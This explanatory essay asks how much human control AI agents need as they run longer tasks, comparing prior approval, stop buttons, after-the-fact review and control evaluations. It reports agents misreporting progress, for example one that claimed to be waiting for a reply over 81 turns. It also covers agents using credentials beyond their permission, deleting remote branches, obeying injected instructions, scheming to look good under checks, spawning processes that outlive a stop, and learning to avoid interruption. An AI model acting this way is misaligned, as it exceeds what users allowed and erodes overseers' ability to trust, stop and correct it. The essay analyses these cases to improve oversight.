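# How much human control is enough as AI systems take on longer autonomous tasks

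## Agents, long tasks and the ways a person can control them

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files. A chatbot returns text and waits for the next question, whereas an agent picks a step, carries it out, reads the result and picks another until it finishes the task or something stops it. Each use of a tool, such as one command or one file edit, counts as one action.

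Human control over an agent means a person can decide what it may do, stop it, check what it did, or limit the damage it could cause. An agent's overseer is the person responsible for its work, while it runs and afterwards. Oversight was fairly simple when agents worked for a minute or two at a time. Agents now work for hours or days, often with many running at once, and no overseer can watch every step. The people who build, buy and regulate these systems have to decide how much control is enough, and they disagree.

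*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, separates the model from its harness. The harness is the software around the model that determines what information reaches it, which tools it can use and when a run ends. A model's authority to act may not match its capability, since a company can give a strong model no authority or carelessly give a weak one broad credentials. Permissions, stop buttons and logs are all part of the harness, so much of human control depends on how someone sets it up.

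### An overnight migration

The software company Checkly left one agent to rewrite a service overnight. According to *The Overnight Agent* (2026), a third-party account of the project, the agent produced 13,000 lines of deployable code, about a week of engineering work. Checkly released the rewrite to free accounts first, then to paid accounts and finally to enterprise customers, without a production incident.

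A job of this kind starts when an engineer describes what the new service must do, names the parts of the system the agent should leave alone, and gives it access to the code. The agent reads the old program, drafts a plan, and then spends most of the night editing files, running the tests, reading the errors and editing again. In the morning the engineer finds a new version of the program, a set of test results and a log of the agent's actions. Somebody then decides whether to release the new version.

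Tests matter a lot when agents work overnight, because nothing else shows whether the work is on course. In *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*, the AI company Anthropic advises engineers to rewrite the old program's tests so that the same ones run against both the old and new versions, and to have other agents check whether the rewriting made any test easier to pass. The engineers should then confirm that the original program passes the tests and that deliberately broken code fails them.

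A person could step in at four points in this story, and each point has its own standard for adequate control.

Under **prior approval**, the agent carries out an action or a plan only after a person permits it. The engineer might approve the plan at six in the evening and go home, or stay to approve every command that touches a live database.

The engineer can instead let the agent work without asking, but keep the power to stop it. This is called **interruptibility**, which means a person can halt or redirect the agent at any time and the agent does not resist. An alert on the engineer's phone and a working stop command would be enough, as long as the alert wakes someone.

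In **review afterwards**, the overseer checks the log and the results, in full or by sample, once the work is done. Checkly's phased release, which started with non-paying customers, served as a further check of this kind.

The remaining point of control comes before the engineer types the instruction. In a **control evaluation**, testers check whether the safeguards around an agent would prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it. They might tell a model to hide a backdoor in the migrated code, then count how often the backdoor gets past the tests and the reviewers. Testers can similarly run a test suite on deliberately broken code to check whether the tests would catch accidental errors.

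An overseer can combine all four forms of control. People disagree about which are essential for a long task and which an overseer may drop when keeping them means hours of waiting.

### Three meanings of "longer"

A task can be long in the time a skilled human would need for it, in the time the agent runs, or in the number of actions the agent takes. These measures often differ, as with the Checkly job, which was a week long by one and a night long by another.

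In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, though the task should have been short. The two actions that mattered were the renaming and the misdirected message, the only ones that changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues also note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

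In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs, agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer. On tasks that a skilled user finishes in under half an hour, 20.8% of runs took 150 steps or fewer, compared with none on tasks that take the user more than two hours. Success was less closely related to human time. Of the tasks that people find easy, 44% were hard for agents.

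The difference matters because each measure affects a different kind of control. The number of actions determines how many approvals a person must give if every action needs one. The running time determines how long someone has to stay reachable in case the agent needs stopping. The time a person would need to do the same task is a rough guide to how much work there will be to review afterwards. How long users leave agents alone in practice is a separate matter, and depends on trust as well as ability.

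### The time horizon

The best-known measure of task length uses human time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For some tasks it has to fall back on estimates.) It then runs an AI agent on the same task six times. Agents mostly succeed at short tasks and mostly fail at long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, a logistic curve, to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the chance that the agent succeeds is

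*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* log *t*))),

where METR picks *a* and *b* to match that agent's record. The time horizon is the *t* at which *a* − *b* log *t* equals zero, because there *p*(*t*) is one half.

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year.

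METR says the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can safely work alone, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean 27 hours of safe unsupervised work. Agents that succeed at a task are typically several times faster than people. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for work that nobody is watching, and the chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer cannot use the horizon to predict which of these groups a given task falls into.

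The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor held for the new tasks, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. This uncertainty matters in practice if, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, most of the human times in the new set are estimates. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) also found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that difficulty for the AI hardly rose between human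 times of 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A larger gap concerns work whose success is hard to score. METR's original tasks have clear goals that a program can check, and METR found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole. The November update added some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Results still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models. According to the same summary, OpenAI finds that its models do worse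 on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

A test suite can check a migration all night without anyone present. Where no such test exists, a person has to judge the work, and the evidence so far suggests that agents are also weaker at such tasks.

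### The role left to the person

In older debates about automation, a person is "in the loop" if the system cannot proceed without their decision, as when the engineer must give prior approval. A person is "on the loop" if the system proceeds by default while they watch and can step in, as when the engineer has a stop button. Neither arrangement ensures that the engineer has much control. Someone who approves four hundred commands without reading them is still in the loop, and Zhu and Cai warn against taking "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

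Researchers have long divided automation into levels. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment, from the person doing everything to the computer acting without regard to the person. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it by applying the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, since a machine may do nearly all of one and hardly any of another. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces present-day scales for AI agents back to that work and adopts one of them.

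It adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades an agent by the role its design leaves to the user. The paper illustrates all five levels with the same request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Direct everything |
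| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent agree a plan and divide the work | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's share |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Comment, pause the agent, ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it cannot go on alone, or before consequential actions | Permit or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report without asking | Read the activity log, or use an emergency off-switch |

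Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. So even when agents can complete longer tasks, a developer or overseer still has to decide how much autonomy they should have.

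The scale fits some of the four standards better than others. Prior approval of consequential actions is the main control at level 4, and a stop button and a log remain even at level 5. Control evaluation doesn't correspond to any level, because it tests the safeguards whatever role the user plays. The scale also leaves out how much damage the agent could do. Someone observing an agent that summarises articles is at the same level as someone observing an agent that moves money.

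### Stakes and reversibility

The stakes of an action are how much harm it could do if it went wrong and whether anyone could undo it. They have little to do with how long a task takes. One short call to an outside service may affect a live bank or a hospital, as Zhu and Cai point out, while a twelve-hour simulation may affect nothing outside itself.

The stakes of an action depend partly on whether it can be undone, which often determines whether a late check is useful. An engineer can undo an edit to a version-controlled file in seconds and may be able to restore a branch deleted from a shared server, but can't take back a customer list once it has left the company.

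An agent's work is also hard to undo, because restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint leaves its outside effects in place. Wang and colleagues describe systems in which a restored agent can issue the same payment twice. They used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and concluded that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. Restores can fail for the same reason on a company's servers, but the proportions may differ because most of the runs were attempts at benchmark questions.

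### Enough control for what, and against what?

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its coding agent, draws on the company's internal log of agent misbehavior and gives four reasons why an agent may do something dangerous. These reasons can be regrouped slightly into four kinds of failure.

An agent makes an honest error when it works towards the right goal but gets a fact or part of the work wrong. For example, it might mistake a shared database for a test copy or introduce a bug. When one user told an agent to "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else.

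In a misunderstanding, the agent acts on a wrong idea of what the person wanted or allowed. In one case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic distinguishes this from a related pattern it calls overeagerness, in which the agent pursues the right goal but exceeds its permission. For example, one agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The two cases are similar for an overseer, because in both the person might well have refused if the agent had asked first.

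In outside manipulation, a third party plants instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Engineers call this prompt injection.

A model is scheming when it hides its aims from its overseers while pursuing them. Anthropic's fourth category is broader and includes any model that pursues a goal of its own, openly or not. Hiding matters a lot for control because ordinary errors tend to leave traces. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. A scheming model would have reason to avoid leaving such evidence and to behave well whenever it expected to be checked.

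The purpose of control varies too. Wang and colleagues distinguish between completing a task, completing it using only authorised actions, and stopping safely. A migrated service can pass every test even though the agent used a credential it was never given. That result would satisfy an engineer who wanted working code but not a colleague in charge of security. Halting the agent at the first sign of trouble would have satisfied the security colleague but left the engineer with an unfinished program.

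How much human control is enough depends on what the control is for and which failures it has to withstand. Its purpose may be to ensure a correct result, keep the run within its permissions, or prevent serious harm. The failure may be an honest error, a misunderstanding, outside manipulation or scheming by the model. A review the next morning may be enough to catch bugs in a migration, but too late to stop a payment that went out at midnight. A stop button offers little protection against a model that appears to be behaving well, because nobody would see a reason to press it.

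## The case for approving actions before they happen

If an agent must wait for a person's approval before it pays anyone, that person can catch a mistaken payment before it goes out. Stopping the agent or reviewing its work may happen too late to prevent the mistake. Of the four standards, only prior approval guarantees a person the chance to judge a particular action before it happens.

Supporters also make two arguments that don't depend on how often agents make mistakes. The first is that approval keeps a person responsible for what the agent does. The second is that an agent sends messages in its user's name, spends the user's money and logs in with the user's credentials, and only the user's permission makes these actions legitimate. On this view, the agent that hit a login error and went looking for other credentials would have wronged its user even if it had found a password, finished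 the task and broken nothing. If someone reviewed the search the next day, it would be too late to refuse permission.

The consent argument supports permission in advance, but not necessarily for each action. An employee with a company card doesn't call the finance department before every purchase, because the company has already agreed to purchases of that kind. A user also can't consent on behalf of other people. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with access to phone conversations and social media that could publish intimate details without the consent of the people involved. A user who approved the post would be responsible for it, but those people would still have grounds to complain.

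### What happens at an approval

An approval begins when the model chooses an action, such as a command to delete some branches, and passes it to the harness, which checks whether the action needs permission. If it does, the run pauses, and the person sees the command and an explanation of its purpose, usually written by the model. The person can allow the command, refuse it or, in some products, edit it first. If the person refuses, the agent is told and looks for another way to continue. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), a proposal for software with agents at its centre, describes a slightly broader checkpoint, where the run also pauses for clarification or other human input.

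Approval would have helped the user who asked an agent to clean up old branches and may have meant only the local ones. The user would have seen the remote server's name in the command before any branch was deleted, and could have taken a few seconds to limit the command to local branches. But this depends on the user reading the command itself. The description "Remove old branches" is accurate but leaves out the server, and a user who read only that would probably have approved the command.

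### Every action, a list, or a plan

The strictest form of prior approval covers every action, or nearly every one. When Anthropic introduced an alternative in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its coding agent needed approval by default for every file write and shell command. Anthropic called this a safe default but said that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Some developers switched the permission checks off altogether, which Anthropic warned could have destructive results. A rule that interrupts people constantly may therefore leave some of them with less control than a looser rule would.

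A narrower form requires approval only for certain kinds of action, which might include those that can't be undone, cost money, or affect anything outside the agent's workspace (the files and test systems it may change freely). The engineer running an overnight migration could let the agent edit and test code until morning, but require approval before it touches the live database or emails a customer.

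The list of actions that need approval can go in the agent's instructions or be built into the harness, the software that surrounds the agent. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, has advice for those who put approval rules in the instructions and for those whose agents ask for approval unnecessarily. A rule in the instructions works only if the model recognizes when it applies and obeys it. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose that developers specify an application's permitted behavior in advance, including its checkpoints, and have the harness enforce it, so that the limits don't depend on any agent's compliance. This is safer if a model misreads or ignores a rule, but it covers only the kinds of action that someone thought to specify.

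Under plan approval, a person reads and approves a plan, and the agent carries it out without asking again. This suits very long runs, where a request for approval partway through may have to wait until someone wakes up. Luo and Leon-Garcia, for example, mention a 25-hour run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its weakness is that the person makes the whole decision at the start, before anyone knows what the agent will come across.

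### Responsibility and the debate on autonomous weapons

The argument from responsibility draws heavily on the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes three objections to these weapons. The first is that robots of the near future won't be able to make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as telling fighters from civilians. The second is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine. The third is that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no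 moral agent is responsible.

The campaign group Article 36 responded to these worries with the principle of "meaningful human control". Under this principle, humans, not computers and their algorithms, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many scholars and policymakers accepted the principle but had no detailed theory of what it required, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to develop one.

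They first argue that being "in the loop" does not by itself put a person in control. The person may have too little information or too few options, as when the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. The person may also misjudge what the machine can do, or be unable to respond properly in the situation. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a government that simply names an officer as responsible may be treating that officer unfairly and may struggle to convince a court.

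Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that meaningful human control requires tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Whether it does so depends on how it would act if the facts were different. If a commander would call off an attack because there were children at the target, the system tracks that reason only if it would detect children who were there, would not report children who weren't, and would act accordingly. Good results so far don't prove that a system tracks the right reasons. They cite a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

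The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. This understanding may come well before the harm, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commander will answer for its use, and a commander who accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. None of them meets the condition, although all have acted in good faith.

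An approval prompt can help with both conditions, since it lets the person's reasons influence the action and connects the action to someone who can answer for it. But it supports tracking only if the person would have refused a dangerous command, and how often people do so is an empirical question. It also supports tracing only if they understood what they were allowing. If an engineer approves a database command without being able to read it, the prompt provides little beyond a record of approval.

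The choice between approving actions and approving plans also came up in the debate over autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro, a critic of these weapons, holds that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when they plan the operation and choose the weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be indirect, and that the person in control may be far from the effects in time and space. But they doubt that existing procedures are good enough, because giving a general an official duty to assess a weapon doesn't ensure that the general can do it. Before using an autonomous weapon, the general would have to judge how accurate it is, whether it can be used lawfully on that particular battlefield, whether the enemy could tamper with its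 software and whether the staff could switch it off at once.

Their account also implies a limit to what approval can achieve. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war has meaningful control of it and is guilty of an unlawful attack. An overseer may likewise approve a harmful action with full understanding, and the approval then makes clear who is responsible but doesn't prevent the harm.

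### What the United States and China said

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

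These wordings would require very different amounts of human control. "Any military decisions" would include the choice of a single target. A rule about major operations might require a person only to give the order to begin, and leave every later choice of target to machines. Asaro would reject that, and even Roorda would expect more careful planning than the word "involved" implies, since it could describe an officer who merely watches a screen.

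China's published accounts of the meeting don't mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Yang and Wang (2026) quote Xi to the same effect in a longer report in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, and write that Trump named super intelligence, agriculture and energy as fields for cooperation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

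In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, each declared that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that each country had decided separately that the policy was sensible, and that they negotiated only when and how to announce it. They made no formal agreement, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The two governments could work out something more specific for other weapons through the AI dialogue they agreed to establish in September, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The statements so far show that both governments publicly favor human control where the stakes are highest, but they don't commit either government to having a person approve each use of force beforehand.

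### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face make a related case about software agents and conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous ones. They grade systems by how much of a program's behavior the model controls. At the lowest level, the model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next. As the levels rise, it chooses which branch of the program to run, then which tool to call and with what inputs, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

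They then consider how giving the model more control affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, such as efficiency and the amount of help a user gets, but so do risks to privacy, safety and security. They worry most about the highest level, at which the agent can write its own code. At every lower level, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could cause breaches that no developer foresaw, or create a process that overrides a safeguard. They find no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against these risks, and prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. They acknowledge the hope that a fully autonomous general intelligence would help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but argue that people should keep some control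 over such a system too.

In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people compared different warning systems and realised there was no attack. This is good evidence for requiring human approval before an irreversible action, but those people had a second source of information. With only the faulty display, they might well have believed it. Someone approving an agent's command often has only the agent's own explanation to go on.

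It isn't clear how much of today's software Mitchell and colleagues mean to rule out. On their scale, any agent that writes and runs new code is fully autonomous. That would include the agent that rewrote Checkly's service overnight, and the rewrite seems to be a fairly clear example of the benefits they say they can't find. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", and an agent confined to an isolated workspace may not meet that definition. They would be ruling out a large class of existing products under the first definition, but only agents without effective limits under the second, which is much easier to defend but also much less controversial.

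Their evidence consists of product descriptions, news reports and earlier research, so it can suggest which risks grow with autonomy but not how fast. They ask for reliable ways to override agents, clear boundaries and methods of checking that agents stay within them, but they don't specifically insist on prior approval. They want to preserve a person's ability to say "no". A stop button would often be enough, but approval becomes necessary when a "no" during or after the action would come too late.

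### Thousands of actions and one signature

Requiring a person to approve every action is impractical on long tasks because the approvals take too long. The agent that renamed its account to "Alex Turner" in the simulated software company took 98 actions in 22 minutes. At that rate, an agent would take about 2,100 actions in an eight-hour night. If a person spent 15 seconds approving each one, the approvals alone would take almost nine hours, and the agent would be idle during that time. If the engineer went to bed instead, the agent couldn't run even its first command until morning.

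Steps that seem safe one at a time can combine to cause harm, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, and even a reviewer with unlimited patience could miss this. For example, the migrating agent might copy some customer records to test the new service, put the copy in a folder with its error logs, compress the folder to save space, and two hours later upload it to an outside debugging service. Each step has an ordinary explanation. The person who approves the upload sees the name of a compressed folder. They may have forgotten about the customer records, or whoever approved the copying may have gone off shift.

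Approvals given without understanding also undermine the argument from responsibility. They can be worse than no approvals, because the blame for any harm then falls on someone who had no real opportunity to prevent it.

Supporters can answer much of this criticism by requiring approval only for a list of actions instead of for every action. The overseer might then face ten requests in a night and could spend five minutes on each. A list also helps with harmful sequences, since many of them do serious damage only at a step that belongs on the list, such as the upload. The request would have to show the command, what was in the folder and where it came from. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would place part of that duty on designers, because they think designers must not make it impossible or unduly difficult for users to check a system.

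A list still fails when a harmful action doesn't look like anything on it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent that works through ordinary screens can delete files, impersonate its user or spend money on a stored credit card without triggering a warning. The harness may not distinguish a click that confirms a purchase from one that closes a window. The agent in the simulated company needed only to rename an account, which is free and easy to reverse, and send a colleague what looked like a routine question.

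Overseers can also reduce the number of dangerous actions available to an agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself. Similarly, an agent that has a copy of the database but no password for the live one needs fewer approvals because it can do less damage.

The best support for approving plans in advance comes from the example of pilots. Modern aircraft can swerve to avoid a collision, and in a split-second emergency the pilot is normally expected to let them. The pilot remains responsible by checking before the flight, or relying on others to check, that the aircraft will allow them to do what they ought to do. If the pilot could have checked but didn't, they can be responsible for a later accident because of that omission. An engineer who approves a plan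 and goes home is in a similar position, provided they have found out which credentials the agent has, which actions the harness will block and who will receive an alert.

Approving a plan in advance can't settle what an agent should do when something unexpected happens. A plan that says "migrate the service and run the tests" neither permits nor forbids a search for other credentials after a login error. A more detailed plan takes longer to read and may be out of date before the task is finished. Plan approval therefore needs a rule that the agent must check with a person when it departs from the plan, and a way to detect departures. If the agent is responsible for detecting them, the rule depends on its judgment. If an automated check is responsible, the person sees only the cases it flags.

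Most supporters would probably accept having a person approve the plan and the agent ask again before taking any action on the list. For the migration, the engineer would read the plan carefully at six in the evening and perhaps get a phone call at three in the morning, when the agent is ready to change the live database. If nobody answers, the agent has to wait, and the engineer may lose half a night's work. Whether that delay is worth accepting depends on how much harm the change could do and whether a backup exists.

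## The case for being able to stop the system at any time

Interruptibility avoids the delays of prior approval because the agent keeps working unless a person stops it. Supporters argue that good oversight requires someone to be able to intervene when it matters, but not to approve each step.

A driving instructor supervises a learner in much the same way. The instructor watches the road and can use a second brake pedal. If the instructor had to approve every turn of the wheel, the lesson would be impossible and the instructor would be distracted from the traffic.

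A stop can also deal with dangers that nobody thought to include on a list of actions needing approval. A colleague who noticed a second "Alex Turner" in the company chat could have halted that agent without any rule about renaming accounts. People can also use a stop to correct their own mistakes. An engineer may realise at nine in the evening that the plan they approved at six would delete records the company must keep by law.

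### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers evidence that experienced users move towards this kind of oversight. The researchers used two sources of data. Claude Code sessions let them follow a task from start to finish, but in only one product. Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to connect their software to Claude, covers thousands of customers, but there the researchers could examine only single actions, of which they sampled 998,481. To protect privacy, nobody read the underlying records. Claude classified them, for example by how complex a task was and whether a person was involved.

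At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check actions before approving them, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

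The technology news site The Decoder reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new users, and still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. The increase may not mean more supervision. New users can refuse a command at the prompt, so some of the extra interruptions by experienced users may be the same objections made in a different way.

In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had enough help to continue alone. These figures show that people can steer an agent while it works, but they give little evidence about whether people catch dangerous actions.

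On the public API, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The pattern is a problem for supporters of interruptibility, because mistakes are presumably hardest for an observer to spot in complex tasks.

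Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, so a person who stops an agent slightly late can usually repair the damage. But that is still about 8,000 actions, and stopping the agent after one of them would not undo it.

Agents also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its pauses it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. These pauses can help because an agent may detect signs of a problem before an observer does. They don't help when an agent confidently makes a mistake, such as taking the live database for a test copy, because it doesn't stop to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may pause at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary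 questions.

For long tasks, the biggest limitation is that most of these turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, and the previous autumn that threshold was under 25 minutes. Someone who watches an agent for 45 seconds, or checks it several times in 45 minutes, may not supervise it through an eight-hour night. The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' trust and ambition were rising along with capability, and that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

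The study covers one company's models and mostly software work, which is unusually easy to test and review. It also can't show that experience changes how people supervise, because people who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions. The product has since changed too, and by default Claude Code no longer asks users on several plans to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

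Based on these findings, Anthropic opposes rules that make people approve every action, which it expects to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It recommends that policymakers focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has a commercial interest in that recommendation. But academic lawyers have also criticized existing rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act are ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. It adds that regulators, who check only intermittently, lack the tools to oversee agents and intervene when necessary.

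### Four conditions for a useful stop

Stopping an agent prevents harm only if someone notices the problem in time, the agent complies, and halting leaves things in a safe state.

Harm that builds up slowly is hard to notice. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. The agent repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month it had lost money. A person watching any single sale would have seen a customer buying something at a low price. They would have needed a running total of profits and losses to see a reason to stop the agent.

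Overseers have little time to stop an agent because agents work quickly. The agent that called itself Alex Turner took about four and a half actions a minute. If an overseer needs five minutes to wake up, open a laptop and make sense of an alert, an agent that fast will take about 22 more actions. They may be harmless edits, but they may also include a payment. An overseer can get more time by delaying the effects of risky actions, for example by having the bank hold outgoing payments for an hour.

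Whether an agent stops when told to depends partly on engineering. In a simple setup, the harness ends the program regardless of what the model does. But an agent may have started other agents on other machines, or scheduled a job for midnight, and these can keep running after the first program ends. If the stop is only a message to the model, the model also has to interpret it correctly. An agent in the middle of a long task might take "stop" to mean only "stop changing the tests".

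Stopping an agent can itself do harm. Suppose the migrating agent moves customer accounts to a new database in batches, deleting each batch from the old one after copying it. Halfway through, an alert wakes the engineer, who presses stop. Half of the accounts are now only in the new database, which isn't live yet, so those customers can't log in. The nightly backup, which the agent had paused during the copying, is still off. Letting the agent finish might have done less damage, even if the alert was justified.

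So a stop has to do more than freeze the agent. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, treats an interruption as a switch to a different way of behaving, so a robot on the edge of a cliff might step back instead of stopping where it is. For the migration, the equivalent is a procedure that finishes or reverses the current batch, turns the backup on again and records where the work ended. Engineers should write this procedure beforehand and have the harness run it. Otherwise the agent would handle the cleanup, even though its judgment may be the reason someone pressed stop.

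### Learning to avoid interruption

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions without knowing what a stop button is. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because carrying matters more. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is then worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The interruptions have in effect changed the task, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

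"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes keeping interruptions out of what an agent learns about its task. When a person interrupts, the system temporarily overrides the agent's behavior. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it eventually acts as well as it would have if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. It then has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

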